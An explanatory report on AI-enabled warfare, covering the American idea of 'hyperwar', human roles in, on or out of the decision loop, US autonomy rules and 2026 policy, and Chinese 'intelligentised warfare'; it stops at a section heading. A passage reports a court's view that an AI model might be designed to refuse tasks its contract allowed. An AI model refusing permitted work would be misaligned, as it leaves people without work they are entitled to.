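# Hyperwar: how Russia, China and the United States think about AI-enabled warfare and human command

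## What is hyperwar, and who uses the word?

Hyperwar is war in which artificial intelligence (AI), rather than people, makes almost all the decisions, so the fighting runs at the speed of software. The word in this sense is American and dates from 2017. John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general who had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, founder of the Texas AI company SparkCognition, set out the idea in *On Hyperwar*, an article in the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. China and Russia also expect AI to change war, but Chinese military writers call this "intelligentised warfare", while Russian ones write of the "intellectualisation" of command and the "robotisation" of the battlefield. All three countries face the problem of how much a human commander can still decide when there are only seconds to do it.

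That problem is one of command and control, the military term for the people, rules and systems a commander uses to decide what forces do and to make sure they do it. It includes the captain who orders a ship to open fire, the rules on when she may fire, and the network that carries her order to the guns.

### The 2017 definition

Allen and Husain build their definition on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). In a hyperwar, they write, "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from that loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised it to describe how a combatant turns information into action. A fighter pilot, for example, sees another aircraft, works out what it is and where it is heading, chooses a manoeuvre, carries it out, and looks again to see what has changed. His opponent is doing the same, and whoever completes the loop faster acts on a situation the other has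 not yet understood.

Husain, in *AI is Shaping the Future of War* (2021), adds that each phase contains smaller loops, and that a whole war consists of an enormous number of loops running in parallel. Computers handle this well, so he expects AI in every phase to shorten the loop to almost nothing, leaving a slower enemy no time to respond. The argument is most convincing for short loops that involve few facts, such as shooting down a missile. The decision to go to war is different, and Husain told the defence news outlet C4ISRNET in August 2017 that it rests with humans.

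Allen and Husain expect the faster loop to have four consequences. The most relevant to command is what they call infinite, distributed command and control. A human staff can make only so many decisions before it needs rest, and tired people fall back on quick, instinctive judgement. Software does not tire, and anyone who has it can copy it onto cheap hardware, so an armed force could have about as many decision-makers as it has computers, at every level from the single drone to the whole theatre.

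They also predict concurrent action. A force can overpower a larger enemy if it is stronger at one place for as long as the enemy cannot reinforce that place. Finding the place and the moment takes planners a lot of work, because they have to consider the enemy's possible replies and then choose targets, routes and lines of fire. Machines could do this at once for a large group of sensors and weapons, which would gather, strike and scatter before enemy reinforcements arrived. A small force that could repeat this often enough would wear down a much bigger one.

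Supply would become simpler, since robots need no food or medical evacuation. Allen and Husain think autonomous aircraft would need little besides energy and ammunition. They contrast these aircraft with remotely piloted drones, where signal delay makes fast air combat difficult, an enemy can jam the link, and the pilot still suffers the stress of war.

The last effect is instant adaptation. An engineer can copy a trained neural network (the part of an AI system that holds what it has learned) from one aircraft to all the others, whereas a veteran cannot transfer his experience directly to a recruit. The engineer could also swap one network for another, so that a drone specialised in attacking air defences becomes a specialist in air combat.

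Allen and Husain base these claims on what software can do in principle and on its success at the board game Go, which has fixed rules and no hidden information, rather than on field trials. Copying would spread a flaw through a fleet as quickly as a skill. Their claim about supply is more optimistic than the rest of their text, in which human technicians still maintain the machines, with AI helping them read the manuals. Both men also had a commercial interest in the subject, as Husain ran SparkCognition and Allen sat on its board.

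### The story of the destroyer

Allen and Husain describe the same sea battle twice. In the version set in January 2018, a cyber attack that nobody aboard notices corrupts the sensors of a US guided-missile destroyer and locks the crew out of the ship's defensive weapons. A swarm of autonomous weapons then arrives in waves. The sailors in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs the fighting, have seconds or less for each decision and cannot keep up. Within minutes the ship is burning and flooding, and the wounded captain orders the crew to abandon it.

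The other version takes place in May 2027 aboard the fictional USS *Infinity*. Defensive software detects and blocks the intrusion within microseconds and warns the rest of the fleet. The captain puts on an augmented-reality headset, checks that his weapons are ready and uses a hand gesture to launch the "antiswarm battery", a group of aircraft that engage the attackers autonomously. Three strikes still land and sailors die, but the ship survives. Afterwards the captain reflects that he nearly lost the ship at almost every step that needed a human.

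The authors wrote the story to fit their thesis, so it is not evidence about real ships. Yet even in this battle people give the orders to open fire, which fits the definition poorly. The captain launches the battery, and his weapons officer releases the close-in guns.

### An older word that has since loosened

The term "hyperwar" is older than Allen and Husain's 2017 article. They write that in the Second World War it meant a global war with many theatres active at once. After the Gulf War of 1991, American air-power theorists gave it a narrower meaning: a campaign in which stealth aircraft and precision weapons hit an enemy's key points almost simultaneously, as the US-led coalition had hit Iraq's command posts, air defences and electricity supply. Schneider, Horner and colleagues included a chapter by Colonel Richard Szafranski titled "Parallel War and Hyperwar" in *Battlefield of the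 Future*, a US Air University book. The term already implied speed and simultaneity, and the 2017 article added decision-making by machines.

Allen and his co-author have not always kept to that strict sense. *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, their next article, published by the U.S. Naval Institute in August 2018, is mostly about why a small population need no longer mean a weak military. In it they also write that hyperwar comes from speed in every part of the fight, including intelligence analysis and advice to commanders, and not from autonomous weapons alone. People may still take part in the decisions. In a December 2021 talk summarised by the research firm NSI (2021), Allen defined hyperwar as the acceleration of conflict through advancing technologies.

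Under that last definition, almost any army that buys computers to speed up its targeting is preparing for hyperwar. The strict 2017 definition is more useful for comparing countries because a country can fail to meet it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe humans as in, on or out of the loop. A human *in* the loop must approve each action. A human *on* the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it. When humans are *out* of the loop, no one can intervene in time.

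An invented example shows why the choice matters. A warship's radar detects 40 missiles 25 km away, all flying straight at the ship at 800 metres per second. The crew have about 31 seconds before the missiles arrive (25,000 ÷ 800 = 31.25). One operator needs 5 seconds per missile to look at the track, judge it hostile and approve a shot.

With that operator approving each shot, the ship can fire at six missiles before the salvo arrives. The sixth approval comes after 30 seconds, when the salvo is only a kilometre away. In practice, six is an overestimate, because an interceptor needs time to reach its target. The other 34 missiles arrive unopposed. Approving shots at all 40 would take 200 seconds. The missiles cover 160 km in that time, so the radar would have to see more than six times as far.

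If the operator is on the loop instead, software matches an interceptor to every track and fires unless somebody presses stop. The ship can then engage all 40 tracks, if it has enough ammunition. But the operator still has time to examine only six, so the other 34 shots are fired without anyone having looked at the target. If the software has mistaken one friendly aircraft for a missile and he picks tracks at random, his chance of catching the error is six in 40, or 15 per cent. Showing him the doubtful tracks first would help a good deal, provided that the software can identify them.

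Taking the operator out of the loop leaves the ship able to engage the same 40 missiles, but with no stop button. Officers have to exercise their judgement earlier, when they decide to switch the system on and what it will count as hostile. In this example, then, all the gain in speed comes from dropping approval for each shot. The case for removing supervision as well is stronger for a drone far from its base, where an enemy can jam the link that a supervisor would need.

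The ship can still be defended with a person in the loop. Seven operators who divide the sky between them can clear 42 missiles one at a time. If the missiles fly twice as fast, each operator can clear only three, and the ship needs fourteen operators. Alternatively, one operator could approve firing on the whole salvo in a single 5-second decision, with the missiles still 21 km away. The captain of the *Infinity* does something close to this. He is in the loop, but he approves the software's sorting of the targets without judging each one himself.

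Ben Zweibelson, an American military theorist, thinks the drift is already under way. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023) describes operators moving from in the loop to on the loop, and some falling off it altogether as AI outpaces human biology. Husain was more cautious in the C4ISRNET interview than in the definition he had just published. He said that pulling the trigger might need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future, particularly in peacetime and in low-intensity conflict. He thought that giving up too much human control too soon would put safety at risk, but that keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to a faster enemy.

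Much military AI does not fire weapons. Decision support software analyses data or proposes plans and leaves the choice to a commander. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. On the imaginary warship, a screen that ranks the 40 missiles by urgency is decision support, and a battery that picks its own targets and shoots at them is an autonomous weapon.

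The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. Military planners use calculators that compare the strength of two forces to forecast who would win. Husain imagines an AI that divides the battlefield into a grid and works out the balance of forces in every cell for a given span of time, taking into account that a hypersonic missile can affect a larger area sooner than a tank can. The AI then searches for the plan that does the most damage for the least movement and loss, and improves by playing against itself millions of times. If a commander has to approve the plan, this counts as decision support. But by Husain's own account, no human commander could follow thousands of fast-changing calculations, so a commander who approves the plan is taking most of it on trust.

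### Who says "hyperwar"

The label has caught on mainly in the United States and among writers close to NATO. Steel (2021), *Hyperwar*, adopted the 2017 idea in a paper for the American Security Project, a think tank. Scharre's *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, connects the idea with a "singularity" in warfare, the point past which people can no longer keep up with events on the battlefield. The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, was still using the word when it published Kasapoğlu (2025), *Hyperwar, artificial intelligence, and Homo sapiens*.

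Western writers also apply the word to other countries. According to MeriTalk's *Does U.S. Have the AI Smarts for the Coming Hyperwar* (2018), a report from the GLOBSEC NATO Adaptation Initiative said China, Russia and North Korea were working on a hyperwar capability. In a piece that circulates as the Lifeboat Foundation's *Hyperwar Ascendant*, Husain makes the broadest claim, that militaries "the world over" seem to accept hyperwar as a fact.

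That does not fit the vocabulary used in China. A Chinese translation of hyperwar does exist, 超越戰, roughly "war that goes beyond". It appeared in July 2019, when a Taiwanese defence journal printed a translation of the second of the two American articles as Allen and Husain (2019), *改變戰局的人工智慧*. A month later the same journal translated an American analysis of Chinese ideas, Eastwood (2019), *中共的「智能化作戰」概念發展*, and used different terms for the mainland's ideas, namely 智能化作戰 (intelligentised operations), 智能化戰爭 (intelligentised warfare) and 算法博弈 (a contest of algorithms).

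Military writers on the mainland do not appear to use 超越戰, or a more literal coinage such as 超级战争 ("super war"). A stray use is possible in so large a literature, but Chinese authors discuss the same ideas without the word. A contributor to the army newspaper PLA Daily (2020) imagined a fully automated battlefield on which AI systems find targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and plan the strikes, while human supervision weakens or disappears. The writer was describing hyperwar without naming it, and listed it among the risks of military AI. Two civilian scholars in Beijing, Jia and Wang (2020), argue in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* that AI speeds up the "Boyd cycle" (博伊德循环), another name for the OODA loop.

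The usual Chinese scheme sorts wars by the technology of their main weapons. An article in PLA Daily (2019) lists wars of cold weapons, firearms, machines and information, and describes "intelligentised" features as increasingly apparent in the latest conflicts. The Taiwanese analyst Hsieh Yu-lin (2020) reports in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, regards intelligentised warfare as the fifth generation in that series. The scheme does not require removing people from decision-making, and Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, finds that the PLA assumes officers and AI will make decisions together. American specialists on the PLA tend to use terms close to the Chinese one, as Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) do in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*.

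Russian has an obvious equivalent, гипервойна, but Russian military writers do not seem to have adopted it either. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Russian and Chinese writing on AI under the common heading "intelligent warfare", a phrase much closer to the Chinese term than to the American one.

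## How does the United States expect to fight at machine speed, and what does it ask of the commander?

The Pentagon was already working on fast, machine-assisted war when Allen and Husain published their article in 2017. Its planners had the more modest aim of using machines to help commanders decide sooner, while keeping a person responsible for the use of force. That is still the official position at the end of 2026. But the department's published rules do not require a person to approve each shot, and in 2026 officials began planning for machines that act first while people watch.

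### The Third Offset and the human-machine team

In November 2014 Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel launched what became known as the Third Offset Strategy. An offset is a technological lead that makes up for an enemy's greater numbers. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s, and on stealth aircraft, better sensors and precision weapons from the late 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia were acquiring their own precision weapons.

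Robert Work, Hagel's deputy, looked to AI and autonomy for the next military lead. He liked to cite freestyle chess, in which people and computers play on the same side. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a freestyle tournament against grandmasters who also had machines, largely because the amateurs directed theirs better. Work wanted the same division of labour in a headquarters, where the machine would sift data and calculate options and the officer would judge which option served the purpose. In combat, he wanted crewed aircraft to fly with unmanned ones, which would scout ahead or carry extra weapons while the crew chose the targets.

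At a public event in March 2016, Work said that the department would not delegate lethal authority to machines. He said it would let them decide only where events move faster than people can react, such as in cyber defence and electronic warfare. Missile defence moves that fast too, so the exception was potentially large. He also warned that a rival might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

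In April 2017 Work set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's software marked objects such as vehicles in the footage, and analysts interpreted the marks. This was decision support, since no mark triggered a weapon. The software still influenced the outcome, because an analyst short of time looks at the marked footage and may never see an object the software missed.

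### Mosaic warfare

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, began promoting mosaic warfare in the same year. The sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result is called the kill chain. A fighter aircraft can carry out most of the chain alone, but it is expensive, and shooting it down removes all of those steps at once. DARPA proposed dividing the steps among many cheaper parts that a commander could combine at short notice, like tiles in a mosaic. For example, one drone might search for the target while another jams the enemy's radar and a truck 100 km away fires the missile. If the enemy destroys the first drone, another takes over the search.

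There are soon too many possible combinations of forces for a human staff to work through. Ten drones that can search, ten that can jam and ten launchers can form 1,000 different three-part teams (10 × 10 × 10) for a single target. In a 2020 study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, Bryan Clark, Dan Patt and Harrison Schramm proposed having software work through the combinations, an approach they summarized as "human command, machine control".

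In this scheme, the commander first tells the software what he wants done and within what limits. The software then queries the units it can reach by radio to find which could contribute, puts together candidate teams and presents him with several plans. He picks one or changes his instructions, and the software sends out the orders. The commander sets the aim and makes the final choice, but he chooses from a list the software has drawn up and would have to trust that the several hundred teams left off it were worse.

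### The joint network

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors and weapons it already has. "Joint" means all the armed services, "combined" means allies as well, and the domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The strategy, which the Pentagon summarized publicly in March 2022, divides the work into sensing, making sense and acting. Machines collect data and share it between networks that were previously incompatible. Software then merges reports about the same object and recommends a response. The commander decides what to do, and the network transmits the order.

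Imagine an army radar detects a cruise missile heading for a port, and the best-placed interceptor is on a navy destroyer. Without a shared network, staff officers have to call one another to find this out. Suppose that takes ten minutes, and the officer with authority to fire then needs one minute to approve the shot. If software finds the destroyer in five seconds instead, the total drops from 11 minutes to 65 seconds.

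That is a tenfold improvement, and the officer still has a full minute to decide. But his minute now accounts for 92 per cent of the delay (60 ÷ 65), up from 9 per cent, so any large further gain has to come from shortening it. Even a network built purely for decision support therefore makes human approval look like the obstacle, and the case for removing that approval gets stronger as the network improves.

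### Mission command

Mission command gave the American armed forces an answer to the problem of speed long before they had AI. Under this approach, a senior officer gives subordinates an aim and lets them decide how to reach it. The practice grew out of the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and US Army doctrine describes it as the Army's approach to command and control.

A captain might be ordered to hold a bridge so that a supply convoy can cross the river by dawn. If the enemy destroys the bridge at midnight, she can move her company upstream and secure a ford instead, because she knows the convoy has to cross. If her orders had mentioned only the bridge, she would have to ask for new ones.

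Deciding for herself can save considerable time. If her request had to pass through three headquarters, with ten minutes at each on the way up and ten on the way back, she would wait an hour for an answer. The enemy may also have jammed her radio. She knows the state of the river better than anyone above her, and she can run the whole OODA loop at her level. This is why American doctrine favours pushing decisions down to junior leaders. It works only if they are competent and understand the aim, and if their superiors accept that some will make mistakes.

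CJADC2 could help or harm this practice. Clark and his colleagues hoped that planning software would help junior officers most, since a captain has no large staff to compare options for her. But a network that shows a general every platoon on the battlefield also lets him give orders to each one, which doctrine discourages but the technology does not prevent.

A commander who delegates to an autonomous weapon has to settle in advance much of what she would leave to a captain's good sense. Under mission command, a captain also receives an aim and works out the details, but the captain at the bridge abandoned her instructions because she understood what they were for. A drone with orders to attack vehicles near the bridge would go on looking for vehicles there. A court martial could also try the captain, but not the drone, for acting unlawfully.

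### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's rules for fighting at machine speed are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued the directive in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the revision in January 2023. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a department website, called the revision a clarification rather than a major change.

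Officials applying the directive must first classify the weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as one particular column of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general. The software may find the targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. A weapon that can choose its own targets counts as autonomous, even if a supervising operator can stop it.

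All these weapons must leave their commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate", but it attaches some practical conditions:

- Testers have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input.
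- Operators need controls they can understand, clear information on what the system is doing, and a procedure for switching it on and off.
- The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement, and the people who authorise or use the weapon must follow the law of war.

Much of this judgement can take place before launch. Senior officials who review a new design check that it allows for human judgement in planning and using the weapon. A commander who studies an area, confirms that it contains no civilians and sends in a weapon for one hour may meet the standard without seeing any of the targets.

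The directive's wording about "appropriate levels" dates from 2012. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) notes in its annotated copy of the directive that changing this wording would have been very significant, because American diplomats rely on it at the United Nations. The Arms Control Association has criticized the wording as vague, and Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the first version's ambiguities. The American government argues that the wording should be flexible because no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. This is reasonable, since a crew facing a salvo of missiles cannot deliberate as long as a planner choosing a target for next week. But the flexibility also means that outsiders can hardly ever show that a weapon falls below the standard.

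### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They look at the weapon's design, its testing, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and its legality. If the algorithms, mission or intended targets later change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

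The department exempts several uses, mostly defensive ones. The table applies the department's rules to invented examples. "Materiel" means equipment and other objects, as opposed to people.

| Weapon and use | How the directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by the operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A ship's battery that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator can stop it | Supervised defence of a crewed ship | No |
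| The same battery with no means of stopping it | Unsupervised autonomous weapon | Yes |
| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat on operations from attacking drones | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel | No |
| A device that selects approaching cars and stalls their engines with radio waves | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | No |
| A supervised gun that selects and shoots people approaching a base | Its targets are not materiel | Yes |
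| A drone that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model | Autonomous attack | Yes |

The second row covers the warship from the example of the 40 missiles, with its operator on the loop. The Pentagon therefore treats as routine a case in which the operator has time to look at only six of the 40 targets. The fictional captain of the *Infinity* could probably use the same exemption for his antiswarm battery, as long as he could still stop it.

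The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the basic requirement for human judgement still applies. The directive does not cover some systems at all, including cyber weapons, mines and anything that is not a weapon. The last category includes most decision support. A program that proposes 500 targets to a headquarters is not a weapon system under these rules, even if an officer approves all of them.

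### The "human in the loop" error

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, although people often say it does. The phrase does not appear in the text, and much of the directive is a procedure for approving weapons that act without one. It bans no class of autonomous weapon. Even a weapon that hunts people without supervision could be approved if its designers convinced the reviewers that it was lawful, reliable and open to appropriate human judgement, though that would be a hard case to make.

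The Pentagon encourages the misunderstanding. In June 2026 an official told Bloomberg News that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The official was describing the department's practice, or at least its stated practice, which the department can change without amending a rule. The same report gives reason to expect such a change.

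### The rules in 2026

In a new AI strategy memorandum, which Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) sets out to become an "AI-first" force. Hegseth, who heads the department and uses the title Secretary of War, writes that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which AI researchers generally use to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

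One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting) for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and he creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

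Defense One (2026) noted that the strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI. The strategy's public text does not discuss human judgement over the use of force either, although it also has a classified annex. Hegseth did not cancel Directive 3000.09, which still requires weapon developers to follow the ethical principles the department adopted in 2020. But he ordered his AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy.

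The armed forces then revised their doctrine for choosing targets. They approved the new version in April but did not publish it, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. According to NDTV, a new chapter on the future foresees moving from systems in which a human initiates each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may force the United States to adopt completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI and holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war. It describes how targeting may change but does not authorise any particular weapon.

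In June President Donald Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it. The new version should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and officials are to review it every year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

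It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. News reports from September onwards do not seem to mention a new directive, but that is weak evidence that none was issued, since the targeting doctrine also went unreported for about two months. The 2023 text is the latest available to the public, but a newer one may be in force.

The president's memorandum offers some clues to what a revision might contain. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as able to be monitored and corrected when necessary. A human on the loop satisfies that definition. The memorandum does not repeat the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement. It holds commanders accountable, but in a passage about civil liberties and surveillance, not the use of force.

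Trump also rescinded a memorandum Joe Biden had issued in October 2024 and its accompanying guidance. The guidance explicitly required a human in the loop, but only for presidential decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Congress had separately included a similar principle for nuclear weapons in the defence act for 2025.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president could create the command himself, but the Senate would have to approve its four-star commander, and its planned budget powers might need a new law. A day later the acting Secretary of the Army ordered his service to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance so that it can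 field them by the 2028 financial year. These plans concern organisation and purchasing and do not change who may approve a strike.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January strategy also gives the department 180 days to add a clause permitting "any lawful use" to its contracts for AI services. The department was already in dispute over this demand with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account from its court petition. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and in September it insisted on all lawful uses. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

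The second limit was stricter than American policy. Using an autonomous weapon that has passed the legal and senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 is lawful, so the clause Hegseth wanted would cover it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The government replied that a private company should not constrain military action. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers also said the restrictions created uncertainty about how the military could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation.

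Both sides had a valid concern about command. An officer cannot base a plan on a tool that its supplier may restrict during a battle, and unrestricted access is no use if the tool misidentifies a school as a barracks.

In early March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended one of the designations. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, she observed that the Pentagon could simply stop using Claude if it had real security concerns. At the time, the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign against Iran. In August Lin ruled that the designation was illegal and amounted to punishment for criticising the government.

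The government won the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. The department may therefore continue removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Other federal agencies can still use it.

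On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, by the full court if necessary. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still undecided at that point.

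Neither court had to decide whether AI is fit to control weapons. Meanwhile, Trump's June memorandum turned the government's position into general policy. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially alter a military AI system without the government's approval, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate this policy. If the policy holds, limits on autonomous weapons will have to come from Congress, the president or the department rather than the companies that supply the software.

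### Who answers for a decision made by software

Allen and Husain expected machines to make almost all decisions in war. Official policy, even in the targeting doctrine of April 2026, still makes commanders responsible for what their forces do. The two positions can be reconciled, because a commander can be responsible for the result of a fight in which machines make the decisions. For example, a captain who switches on a defensive battery is responsible for having switched it on, even if she never sees a target.

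This arrangement is fair to her, and useful to everyone else, only if she can foresee roughly what the battery will do. She probably can at sea, where the targets are missiles and the system has been tested for years. A drone that searches a town for enemy vehicles is much less predictable, because the enemy will disguise its vehicles and civilians drive vehicles too. The testing and the limits on time and area in Directive 3000.09 are meant to make such a weapon predictable enough for someone to take responsibility for it.

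They also take time, which conflicts with the January strategy. Suppose an autonomous drone depends on a commercial AI model, and the department wants each new version in service within 30 days of release. If a new version changes the drone's algorithms substantially enough to fall outside the earlier approval, the directive calls for new senior reviews before development and before fielding, with testing in between. Officials could hardly complete all that in a month. They would have to keep the old model, obtain a waiver for urgent military need, or set a high bar for what counts as a substantial change. In that last case, a commander would be answering for software tested less thoroughly than the version she trained on.

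## What does China mean by intelligentised warfare?

Intelligentised warfare (智能化战争) is the People's Liberation Army's name for the next stage of warfare, in which AI will matter as much as computer networks and precision weapons do today. The term refers to the dominant technology, whereas "hyperwar" refers to how few decisions people make. It also has an official importance that "hyperwar" has never had, because the Communist Party's view of which stage war has reached guides the PLA's preparations.

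### The form of warfare

Chinese theorists call each stage a "form of warfare" (战争形态). Jia and Wang, the Beijing scholars who wrote about AI and the Boyd cycle, define a form as the way an armed force produces fighting power from its people, weapons and organisation, given the economy and science of its time. Today's form is informatised war, which is built on sensors, networks and guided weapons. It followed cold weapons, hot weapons (firearms) and mechanised war. By this definition, a new weapon alone does not make a new form. The tank changed war so much because armies built armoured divisions around it, trained crews and mechanics, and could draw on industries that supplied fuel and spare parts.

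The scheme comes from Marxism, in which the way a society produces goods shapes the rest of its life, including its wars. Jia and Wang quote Friedrich Engels, who wrote that once armies put a technical advance to use, it almost forcibly changes how they fight, often against their commanders' will. Mao Zedong argued in 1936 that a commander can be inventive, but only within "objective, material conditions". Puranen and Kukkola find a paraphrase of Engels in *Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook, and point out that Russian military thought has the same Marxist roots.

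In this theory, officers recognise the form of war rather than choose it. Party and PLA leaders officially decide what the current form is and combine it with a "primary strategic direction", the region where they most expect to fight, to draw up the military strategic guidelines, which govern how the PLA develops. In the current guidelines, the form is informatised warfare and the direction is the seas to the east and south-east, which means Taiwan and the South China Sea. The form also determines the "main style of operations", which guides how units adapt their tactics. If the leadership declared that war had become intelligentised, the change would eventually affect the exercises of individual brigades.

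Puranen and Kukkola see forms of war as less objective than this. They treat ideas about the character of war as beliefs that officers share and revise as they watch foreign wars and their rivals. If they are right, a whole armed force can be mistaken at once, and an official answer makes the mistake harder to correct. Some Chinese writers express little doubt. In September 2025 the military author Chai Shan wrote in the PLA's newspaper that air warfare will be "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized", according to The Washington Times (2026).

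### From the 2015 white paper to the 2026 plan

The idea entered official documents gradually. In its 2015 defence white paper, the Chinese government mentioned smart and unmanned weapons but still described war as becoming informatised. In the 2019 white paper, it added that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". Official sources still describe the shift to intelligentised warfare as being in its earliest phase, and Puranen and Kukkola found no official estimate of when it will be complete.

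Chinese interest in military AI grew quickly between the two papers. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), an early American study of Chinese military thinking about AI, describes a run of high-level PLA seminars after the computer program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In July 2017 the government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed for China to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. The plan listed command decisions, simulation and defence equipment as military uses but gave no detail. It also endorsed military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces. By late 2025 China had not published a strategy specifically for military AI.

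That autumn Party and military writers published a series of articles on "new quality combat forces" (新质战斗力), a phrase for military power based on emerging technology. Hope notes in *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* that Xi Jinping first used the phrase in January 2019 and in 2024 paired it with an economic slogan, "new quality productive forces". The pairing is close to Engels's argument that how armies fight depends on economic production. A *People's Daily* article in November 2025 described the productive forces as a "key variable in reshaping warfare".

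Zhang Youxia, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, called for breakthroughs in these forces the same month. He lost his post in January 2026 (*The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, 2026), but the policy continued. In March the National People's Congress adopted the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* compares it with the earlier plans from Xi's time in office and finds new references to unmanned and intelligent warfare and to an intelligentised military system.

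The defence publisher Janes also lists the transition to intelligentised warfare among the plan's military priorities. Liao and Arostegui (2026), in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*, point out that the plan covers the last major planning cycle before 2035, the PLA's deadline for "basically" completing its modernisation. Planners made a parallel change for the civilian economy, replacing "digitalization" with "digital and intelligent transformation", according to People's Daily Online's *Digital and intelligent transformation brings new opportunities* (2026).

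However, the leadership does not seem to have declared a new form of warfare. At the end of 2025, Puranen and Kukkola still gave informatised warfare as the form of warfare in the guidelines, and descriptions of the 2026 plan mention no change. Xi may be unhappy with the theory his officers have produced. The plan includes a programme to modernise military theory, which Tang takes as a sign of dissatisfaction. New regulations on theoretical work, which took effect on 1 March, also point that way, because they set standards for judging whether a theory makes the PLA fight better. The programme would prove little by itself, since five-year plans so often repeat old phrases.

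### The operation system and how to paralyse it

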